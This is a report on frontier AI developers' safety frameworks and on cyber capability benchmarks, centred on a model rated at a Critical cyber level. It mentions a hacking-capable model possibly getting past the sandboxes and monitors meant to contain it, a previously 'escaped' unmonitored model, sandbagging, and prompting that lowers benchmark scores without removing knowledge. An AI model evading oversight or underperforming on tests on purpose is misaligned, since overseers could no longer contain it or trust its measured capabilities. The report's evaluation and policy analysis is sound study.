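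### Five criteria for a tracked risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version, covers only severe harm. By this it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI sets thresholds for a risk, and calls it a "tracked category", if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a path by which frontier AI leads to severe harm.
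- Measurable: tests can closely track the abilities involved.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model reaches the bar for severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers using the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can stop it once it has begun.

OpenAI tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It doesn't publish its judgment on each criterion, but it words the criteria clearly enough to try applying them to four kinds of misuse.

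| Criterion | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Autonomous weapons | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes | Yes, but rarely through frontier AI | Disputed |
| Measurable | Partly | Yes | Not by testing a general model | Partly |
| Severe | Yes | In the worst cases | Yes | Not as OpenAI defines it |
| Net new | Yes, for novices | Yes, in scale and cost | Mostly no | In scale and cost |
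| Instantaneous or irremediable | Irremediable | Instantaneous | Instantaneous | Usually neither |

Biological weapons and cyberattacks both meet OpenAI's criteria, including the last, which requires harm to be instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI might have had to drop both if it had required harm to be instantaneous and irremediable. A pandemic takes weeks to spread, but a vaccine takes far longer to arrive. Engineers can often repair the damage from a cyberattack within days, but a hospital that loses power feels the harm immediately.

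Severity is the criterion that cyber meets least clearly. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, far below the threshold, and no cyberattack is known to have killed thousands of people. Cyber still qualifies because the criterion requires only a plausible threat model, such as a long power grid failure. It meets the "net new" criterion because that criterion also covers harms that are new in scale, cost or type of attacker. People were breaking into networks long before 2021, but a lone criminal could not attack dozens of well-protected organisations at once.

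Autonomous weapons would easily be severe enough for a threshold. They fail to qualify mainly because armies already had weapons before 2021 that could find and strike their own targets, and because the abilities these weapons need don't require a frontier model. The freelancers who used Claude to build software for an explosive drone swarm are a harder case. If a model lets a few people build what once took an arms company, both the type of attacker and the cost of building the weapon are new, and a developer could in principle measure that change. The threshold would then cover weapons engineering, whether or not the weapon chose its own targets.

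Disinformation fails OpenAI's criteria largely because of how the company counts harm. Tricking voters on a large scale might change who governs a country without killing anyone or costing a measurable sum. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that extreme harm could also mean serious disruption of the social and political order, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues could count civilisation-wide damage to democracy as catastrophic. Disinformation could be severe enough under either definition. The first version of OpenAI's framework tracked persuasion, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved it to the company's usage rules and its investigations of influence operations. OpenAI says persuasion doesn't fit the criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails.

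### Why nuclear weapons have no threshold

OpenAI used to track all four CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of "research categories", which have no High or Critical thresholds. The same list includes sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test.

OpenAI has no capability threshold for nuclear risk, although it is among the gravest risks on the company's list, because the company cannot design an adequate test for it. Much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, so OpenAI cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Fissile material is also hard to get. OpenAI still expects nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, and it trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about either.

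OpenAI has a capability threshold for chemical weapons but no separate tests for it. It rates the combined biological and chemical category using biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. This is risky because a model's abilities in neighbouring fields may differ. Amazon's study, for example, found material uplift for radiological plans but not for chemical ones.

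### High and Critical

High means a model significantly increases an existing danger, while Critical means it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

| Level | Biology and chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| High | Helps a novice create a known threat | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of important flaws |
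| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out all the engineering of a biological threat without human help | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction |

The thresholds in the biological column depend mostly on how much the model helps people, novices at High and experts at Critical. The cyber column describes what the model can do by itself and doesn't mention an attacker. An evaluator can test cyber capability by giving the model a target, whereas a biological test has to stand in for months of physical work.

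OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a model that reaches the High threshold in cyber to have safeguards against its own misaligned behaviour before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. It does not require this at High in biology. The framework explains that a model skilled at hacking might get past the isolated environments and monitors that OpenAI relies on to control every other risk. This is a better argument for treating cyber separately than a comparison of death tolls, because the ability to find zero-days might help a model get out of its test environment, while knowing how to make a toxin would not. OpenAI published the framework in April 2025, and fifteen months later its models did much what it had described.

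In both columns, OpenAI must "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

### How other developers treat cyber

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, sets four capability thresholds, none of them for cyber operations. They concern known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The automated research threshold covers fields such as weapons development and energy as well as AI, although Anthropic tests only AI research for now. Versions from 2024 and 2025 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate but set no fixed threshold for them.

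A developer can restrict a capability without having a threshold for it, as Anthropic has done for cyber risk with its split between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. But without a threshold, outsiders cannot tell in advance when a restriction is due, or notice that it is late.

Anthropic's biological thresholds have become more precise. In 2025 its policy referred to "moderately resourced state programs", according to the change log (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes, and its criterion is whether the model could replace one of a few hundred leading specialists. This partly answers the complaint that developers describe attackers too vaguely to test for them.

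The commitments have become weaker in one respect. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it separated what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will determine the pace of development. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about such limits is better than promises the company wouldn't keep, but that the net effect depends on how Anthropic and its competitors act. OpenAI may similarly relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than that developer, and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

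Version 3 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, has one cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps attackers with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. An earlier version had a second threshold for attacks that a model carries out autonomously. Version 3 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

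Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, defines cyber risk by three outcomes that a model could uniquely enable: the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network, the automated discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days, and widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams. The MIT repository, however, puts fraud in a different subdomain from cyberattacks, and Gabriel and colleagues put it under harmful content.

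OpenAI has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy regulators. OpenAI (2026) published it in May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The second framework has three tiers for cyber, the highest of which closely matches the Preparedness Framework's Critical level.

| Developer and version | Status of cyber | What defines the threshold |
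|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Two thresholds | Mainly the model's autonomy |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three tiers | Uplift to small organisations in the middle tier, autonomy in the top one |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | Not applicable |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | One threshold | Uplift to attackers |
| Meta, February 2025 | Three outcomes | Mainly automation, plus the scale of fraud |

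A model's rating can depend on whether the developer's threshold measures uplift or autonomy. Suppose a model can find flaws in a browser only if an expert keeps steering it away from dead ends. With its help, the expert might do a year's work in a month, which could meet an uplift threshold. But the model would not reach Critical under OpenAI's framework, because it needs the expert's guidance throughout.

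OpenAI's second framework also has a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. NotPetya would have met it, as would a cyberattack as deadly as the Texas winter storm of 2021, but neither would count as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework. The second framework adds harmful manipulation, although OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and has not defined tiers for it. OpenAI therefore tracks different risks when it complies with the law than when it sets its own priorities.

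### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models improved their scores on hacking challenges from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November 2025. By then, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach the High capability threshold for cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released the first model that it treated as High.

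Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. After further tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the threshold.

The strongest evidence came from two long tests on real software. In the first, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some standard tools and the goal of compromising it. They supervised the work for safety, but could not offer ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. In the second test, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control of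 a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Astra also scored 100% on a public set of tasks that involve turning known browser flaws into exploits, but some of those flaws may have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore assembled a set of 20 flaws that became public after the training data ended. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

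Irregular, an outside security lab, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. Astra also found zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

The Critical rating depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened" in the threshold. OpenAI's two long tests covered one browser and one operating system, and the attack on the operating system required an existing account on the machine. Irregular tested Astra against more kinds of product, but the model had no success against the best protected ones. A strict reader could have rated Astra High. OpenAI's reading is still reasonable, because its framework treats test results as a lower limit on what a model can do, and because Astra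 did the work without expert guidance. A few months of extra caution is also less harmful than releasing a Critical model under High safeguards.

### What OpenAI had to do, and what it did

The framework required OpenAI to halt development of any model that had reached the Critical level, or that the company expected to reach it, until it had specified Critical-level safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until the right safeguards were in place.

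On 7 August OpenAI introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model and monitoring of all its tool use. It paused the activities that did not yet meet these controls and let the rest continue, which is not quite a halt. Version 2 of the framework had not specified the Critical standard, so OpenAI wrote it and judged its own compliance at about the same time. One could argue that the duty to halt ended once the new controls existed, or that nothing should have continued until somebody had checked that they worked.

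The break-in at Hugging Face had already caused a separate pause in training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer and restarted on 28 August, four days before OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical. The new monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so had not been monitoring it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A threshold does not protect against that mistake, because it takes effect only when a developer suspects that a model is near it.

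Before release, OpenAI had to protect against malicious users and Astra's own unauthorised actions. It trained Astra to resist attempts to get round its refusals. On a set of such attempts about hacking, Astra refused 91.5%, while Sol refused 59%. Software filters and monitoring are meant to catch much of what Astra doesn't refuse. OpenAI also limited who could use the most advanced cyber functions. It released the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

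The safeguards report for Astra includes three catastrophic scenarios: a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The financial intrusion might not reach the framework's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. In practice, OpenAI seems to plan for cyberattacks somewhat smaller than those that justify the category.

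Across the three tracked categories, Astra reached Critical in cyber and High in biology and chemistry, but stayed below High in self-improvement. A single rating for "cyber and CBRN weapons" would either have required a halt because of biological abilities that Astra did not show, or have obscured by averaging the cyber ability that did require one.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. On 18 August the company promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November, describes such safeguards, from isolated environments during research to protections against misuse after release. The post is not a new version of the framework, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December.

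### Is the list too short?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could raise their scores considerably without new science. The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework.

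Two of the findings closely match the Astra case. Companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and OpenAI did this for its Critical threshold. They also use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. OpenAI puts numbers on "severe", but it does not say how likely a severe harm must be for the risk to be unacceptable.

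Coggins, Saeri and colleagues criticized coverage more directly in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025). They compared the framework with the MIT repository, which Saeri helped to create, and found that the framework calls for evaluation of only a small minority of the repository's 24 subdomains. Most of the harms that people attribute to AI, including discrimination, loss of privacy and fraud, could therefore get worse without triggering any response under the framework.

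OpenAI says in the framework that it set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that it handles lesser harms through other policies. This is convincing for many of the missing subdomains. A model that works less well for some social groups needs fixing, but a rule that halts development is ill-suited to that problem. A test before release would also reveal little about harms that depend on how millions of people use a model over several years. A longer list of risks could leave the same evaluators less time for a test like the one on the browser.

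Counting subdomains is also a poor measure of coverage. The repository's subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm counts once, although OpenAI has separate thresholds for two of the risks in it. Marking the whole subdomain as covered would overstate coverage, because it includes autonomous and nuclear weapons, which have no thresholds.

The reply works less well for risks that are grave but new. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks begin from fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence. The weaknesses that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found in widely used cryptography are an example of such a risk. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers working exploits and attacks on well-protected systems, but not a mathematical result, even if that result could eventually expose more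 secrets than any single exploit. Anthropic has no cyber threshold for such a result to cross. Both companies restricted the findings, though the wording of their thresholds did not clearly require it.

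## How cyber capability is tested and what the tests show

A threshold for hacking ability is useful only if evaluators can tell whether a model has crossed it. They can ask the model questions about hacking, check whether it refuses to help attackers, or give it a computer system and see whether it breaks in. A model could answer many questions about hacking correctly, refuse almost every request to help attackers, and still be unable to break into anything, so none of these tests can replace the others.

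Test designers choose a risk category for hacking before they write any questions, and that choice affects the result. One well-known benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) groups hacking with weapons of mass destruction, while another groups it with money laundering and arson.

### Questions about dangerous knowledge

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 2,225 are about cybersecurity, 1,520 about biology and 412 about chemistry.

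Publishing dangerous questions would help attackers, so WMDP tests related knowledge instead. Experts started from threat models and wrote questions about what an attacker would need to learn first, or about one component of a weapon. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and reviewers removed any that seemed too sensitive. To score a model, a program checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability. Random guessing would score about 25%.

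Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. They also checked whether the public questions are a fair substitute for more dangerous ones by testing two models on 122 biology questions that the reviewers had removed. Both models did about as well on these as on the public biology questions. The check did not cover cybersecurity.

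Even a low score can mislead readers about what a model knows. A later version of *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) used an instruction to pick an answer at random whenever a question might involve something hazardous. This lowered accuracy on the chemistry questions without removing any knowledge from the model.

About 65% of WMDP's cyber questions are about finding flaws and preparing exploits, while only 21 questions, or 1%, are about gathering information on a target. Li and colleagues chose this emphasis because preparing an exploit is often the hardest part of an attack and can take years. The emphasis makes sense for sophisticated cyber weapons but fits ordinary crime less well, since most attacks don't need a new flaw.

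Combining the subjects into one score also hides differences between them. In 2024 the open model Yi-34B answered 76.3% of the biology questions correctly but 45.8% of the cyber ones. Its average over all the questions would be 58%, which is far from either score. The gap does not show that the model was more dangerous in biology, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty.

Those scores are now out of date. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives biology scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Developers still use the benchmark. Reflection included the chemistry questions in its November 2026 report on Beam, but kept that score separate from biology and cybersecurity and warned that high accuracy alone does not demonstrate an ability to make chemical weapons.

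WMDP is also meant to test "unlearning", or removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Li and colleagues developed a method that reduced one small model's cyber score from 42.9% to 24.9%, about the score expected from guessing, while its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell by only 1.5 points. But the method also removed much of the model's general knowledge of computer security, which defenders need. Li and colleagues therefore suggested giving approved users the original model, an early form of trusted access. The method does not stop people from retraining an open-weight model on the same material.

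### Refusals, sorted by hazard

Refusal tests measure which requests a model refuses. A prominent example is AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). One of its twelve hazard categories, "indiscriminate weapons", covers CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives and counts as a physical hazard. Hacking has no category of its own and is an example under "nonviolent crimes", which MLCommons considers unlikely to cause physical harm. Lethal autonomous weapons have no category either.

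Each test item is a single message to a chatbot. Some are open requests for help, while others use a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. The official set has 1,000 messages per category, and MLCommons keeps it secret so that developers can't train their models on it. A group of AI models judges each answer, and people check a small share of the judgments. An answer can include general information that a search engine would return, but it fails if it gives a malicious user obscure knowledge or turns public information into a plan of action. The chatbot gets one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent, for the whole test and for each category.

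The categories determine how much each kind of failure affects the overall score. The definition of nonviolent crimes lists six kinds of crime. If a sixth of the messages in that category concern hacking, a model that helps with all of those and refuses everything else would fail 17% of the category but only 1.4% of the whole test. A model that helps with every request about indiscriminate weapons and refuses everything else would fail 8.3% of the whole test, six times as much. If hacking had its own category, the first model would fail all of it, making the problem easy to see.

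A good grade shows that a chatbot resists simple malicious requests made in one message. It doesn't show whether its safeguards would hold if an expert spent an afternoon trying to get round them. The grade also doesn't measure how often the model wrongly refuses defenders, because the test messages represent malicious or vulnerable users. Ghosh and colleagues say they did not develop their categories to assess the risk of actual harm.

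OpenAI's refusal test for GPT-6 Astra is more informative about cyber because it covers only hacking. Its result still doesn't apply equally to every user, because OpenAI makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

### Do safety benchmarks agree?

Refusal is harder to test in agents because an agent might refuse to describe malware but still run a command that downloads and starts it. Researchers have therefore built separate safety benchmarks for agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) compares 40 of them.

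These benchmarks were mostly developed independently and start from inconsistent threat models. To compare them, Li, Fung and colleagues used ten risk categories drawn from earlier surveys. Their category for direct misuse combines hacking, fraud, CBRN threats and disinformation. Others include prompt injection, mistakes in using tools, and loss of human control. Together, the benchmarks cover a broad range of these risks, but often in little depth. They test external threats, such as malicious users, much more than problems that start with the agent itself.

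The benchmarks also rank the safety of models differently. The researchers ran twelve models on four benchmarks, which covered direct misuse, prompt injection and agents that break implicit rules to reach a goal. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.10 (p = 0.94) on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Four unrelated rankings would produce a W of about 0.25 on average, so the study found no sign that a model's rank on one benchmark helps predict its rank on the others.

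This means that calling one model "safer" than another is not very informative unless you name the risk. None of the benchmarks is necessarily bad, because refusing a malicious user and ignoring an instruction hidden in a web page may be different skills.

### Giving the model something to break into

Task tests measure what a model can do, usually with its safeguards switched off. The simplest are capture-the-flag exercises, which come from security training and competitions. The designer hides a piece of text, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model passes if it finds the flag, which makes scoring easy and objective. However, the test system always has a flaw to find, which a real attacker can't count on.

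In an exploit benchmark, the model is given software with a known flaw and must produce a working exploit, which the evaluator runs to check. A high score shows technical skill unless the model has seen the answers in its training data. Astra's perfect score on the public set ExploitBench fell to 39.0% when OpenAI rebuilt the test with recent flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The second figure is rough because the new set has only 20 flaws, but the drop is too large to dismiss.

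A cyber range is a simulated network of computers in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. The UK's AISI built one called The Last Ones, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a person 20 hours by AISI's estimate. AISI records how often a model finishes and how many steps it completes on average. The average shows progress even before any model can complete the whole attack.

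A model that completes a range can coordinate a long attack without human help, at least against that network. But according to AISI, the ranges it used in spring 2026 had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also started the model inside the network, so these tests did not measure how well it could break in from outside.

Results also depend on the scoring rule. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. Under that rule, a model that succeeds once in several attempts scores the same as one that succeeds every time. Difficulty labels can be misleading. On Irregular's tests with real software and hardware, Astra solved 30% of the "Medium" challenges but 39% of the "Hard" ones. GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the Hard ones.

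### From beginner tasks to Zero Energy

The scores have risen so quickly that results from early 2026 already belong to history:

| Date | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2025 | AISI's expert capture-the-flag tasks | No model could solve one |
| April 2026 | The same level of task | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
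| May 2026 | The Last Ones | A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower, another AISI range | The later Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 |
| September 2026 | ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra scored 100% |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra finished every completed run |

The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports AISI's statement that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier.

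AISI also summarises progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The horizon would become about 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate, and about 5.9 times as long at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than the faster trend predicted.

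Zero Energy was meant to last longer than the earlier ranges. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models still found a route without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

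Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. The 12 successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this one network, but they don't show that it could break into 12 different ones. AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user should not get the same help.

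Several of these tests are now saturated, meaning that the best models score too high for the tests to distinguish between them. ExploitBench is saturated in its original form. Zero Energy's success rate no longer separates the two Astra models, although their times and costs still do. Models still have room to improve on other tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, another exploit benchmark, and Irregular's hardest tier remained unsolved in its September comparison.

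### Which phase of an attack gets cheaper

A higher score matters to an attacker only if a lack of the tested skill was limiting the attack. Google DeepMind's evaluation framework offers one way to check this, which is to split an attack into phases and assess how much AI helps with each.

In *Hacking with AI*, Hamin and Scott (2024) divide a cyberattack into five phases: reconnaissance, gaining access, moving through the system, causing the intended harm, and evading defences. For each phase, they ask whether AI makes skilled attackers more effective and whether it lets new people attempt it. Helping skilled attackers could improve espionage, and enabling new ones could lead to many more ordinary crimes.

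Hamin and Scott combined published research with a June 2023 experiment in which people with different levels of skill played hacking games using either ChatGPT or search engines. AI seemed most useful for deceiving people, and it helped both novices and experts do this. Novices also produced working code faster with AI but were poorly placed to notice its mistakes. Hamin and Scott found no evidence that AI was better than existing tools at finding flaws, or that it could carry out several phases of an attack without human help. Both conclusions are now out of date, but the method still works.

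Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a company takes 200 hours of skilled work:

| Phase | Hours without AI | Reconnaissance twice as fast | Gaining access takes no work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Gaining access | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Moving through the network | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Evading defences | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Causing the harm | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 195 | 40 |

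Doubling the speed of reconnaissance saves five hours, or 2.5% of the total. Even if reconnaissance took no time, the saving would be only 5%. Removing the work of gaining access saves 80%, so the same people could carry out five attacks in the time one used to take.

In general, if a phase accounts for a share *p* of the total work and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the remaining work is 1 − *p* + *p*/*s* of the original. For reconnaissance in this example, *p* is 0.05 and *s* is 2, which gives 0.975. Speeding up one phase can also make another the bottleneck. Once gaining access takes no work, moving through the network makes up half of the work that remains, so doubling its speed would save 25% of that work, compared with 5% of the original total before.

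The phases therefore need separate tests, and an evaluator has to know which phase most limits a given attacker. A criminal who buys stolen passwords, for example, may already have cheap access. Separating the phases becomes less useful when an agent can carry out all of them for $168, as on Zero Energy, because little human work is left to divide up. The remaining obstacles may then lie outside the phases, such as turning stolen data into money without getting caught.

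### The objection that capability is not risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, make a broader objection. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The risk from a hazard depends on how often it leads to harm and how bad the harm is.
2. A benchmark identifies a hazard and measures how well a model performs a task related to it.
3. Whether attackers use this ability depends on other things as well, such as whether it cuts their costs, lets them attack more people at once, is easy to use or helps them avoid detection.
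4. The damage depends on who the attackers are, whether AI makes a new kind of attack possible, and how many new people it enables to attack.
5. So a benchmark score by itself cannot show how much risk a model poses.

Phishing is Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example. AI could write convincing phishing emails by late 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing. Some scammers may not want convincing emails, because an obviously suspicious message puts off careful people and leaves only the most gullible. A benchmark that rewards fluent writing would then measure the wrong skill. They acknowledge that criminals may instead have been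 adopting AI gradually.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also warn that researchers can spend years on a threat that hardly materialises. Since 2013, thousands of papers have studied tiny changes to images that make AI systems misclassify them. In early 2025, they knew of no documented case in which an attacker had used the technique in its mathematical form to cause harm in a working system.

The argument is sound, and step 5 applies to every test described here, but capability tests are still useful. If no model can do something, attackers can't use AI to do it, whatever their motives. A capability test can also give early warning, whereas crime statistics appear only after people have become victims.

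### What happened in 2026

For most of 2026, events seemed to support Lukošiūtė and Swanda. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, and software makers released fixes at record rates over the following months. Yet *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks by late September. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the head of the NCSC warned on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents over the coming months, but that experts had still not seen exploitation rise with the number of known flaws.

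Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported intrusions by people using AI agents with software built for authorised testing. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The attacks had become faster, cheaper, more persistent and more numerous, largely because the testing software was widely available and attackers could combine it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

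Lukošiūtė and Swanda list cost, scale and ease of use among the reasons for adoption, so their framework explains the rise better than a benchmark score could. It also explains the delay, because attackers needed a model that was good enough, cheap and easy to obtain rather than the best in the world. In their framework, new kinds of attack would make the impact worse, but these have been less important so far.

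The capability tests did provide a warning, however. Given the lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, a simple projection from April would have shown many more people gaining similar abilities between August and November. The rise the NCSC observed began in that period. The timing may be a coincidence, since AISI cautioned that the earlier lag did not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. The attackers behind the rise may also not have needed such advanced abilities.

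AISI's report on Zero Energy addresses one of the critics' recommendations, to include economic measures in evaluations. A price of $168 is a better guide to who might use such an ability than a success rate is, although an attacker would also have to get past the safeguards or obtain a model without them. The day AISI published the result, the NCSC, Britain's cyber defence agency, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), urging all organisations to reassess their risks.

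The size of the rise in real attacks is still unclear because the reported warning gives no number. AI-assisted attacks may also rise without an increase in attacks overall, since some of these criminals would previously have done the same work by hand. Counting victims and losses over time would show whether attacks have increased overall, which testing a model cannot show.

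## Misuse categories in law and public policy

AI developers can rewrite their own safety frameworks, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but not the misuse categories in statutes. These categories can determine whether a company must test a model, report an attack to the government or pay a fine. Small differences in wording therefore matter a great deal, and lawmakers have defined the category for cyberattacks in several incompatible ways.

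### The "dual-use foundation model"

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. The order, which the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), placed duties on companies developing a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and worked across a wide range of contexts. It also performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples of the danger:

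- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation"
- evading human control or oversight by deception or concealment

The CBRN example concerns uplift to novices, while the cyber example concerns what a model can automate, much like the thresholds OpenAI later wrote. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, so the category was based on the model's capabilities rather than its likely use.

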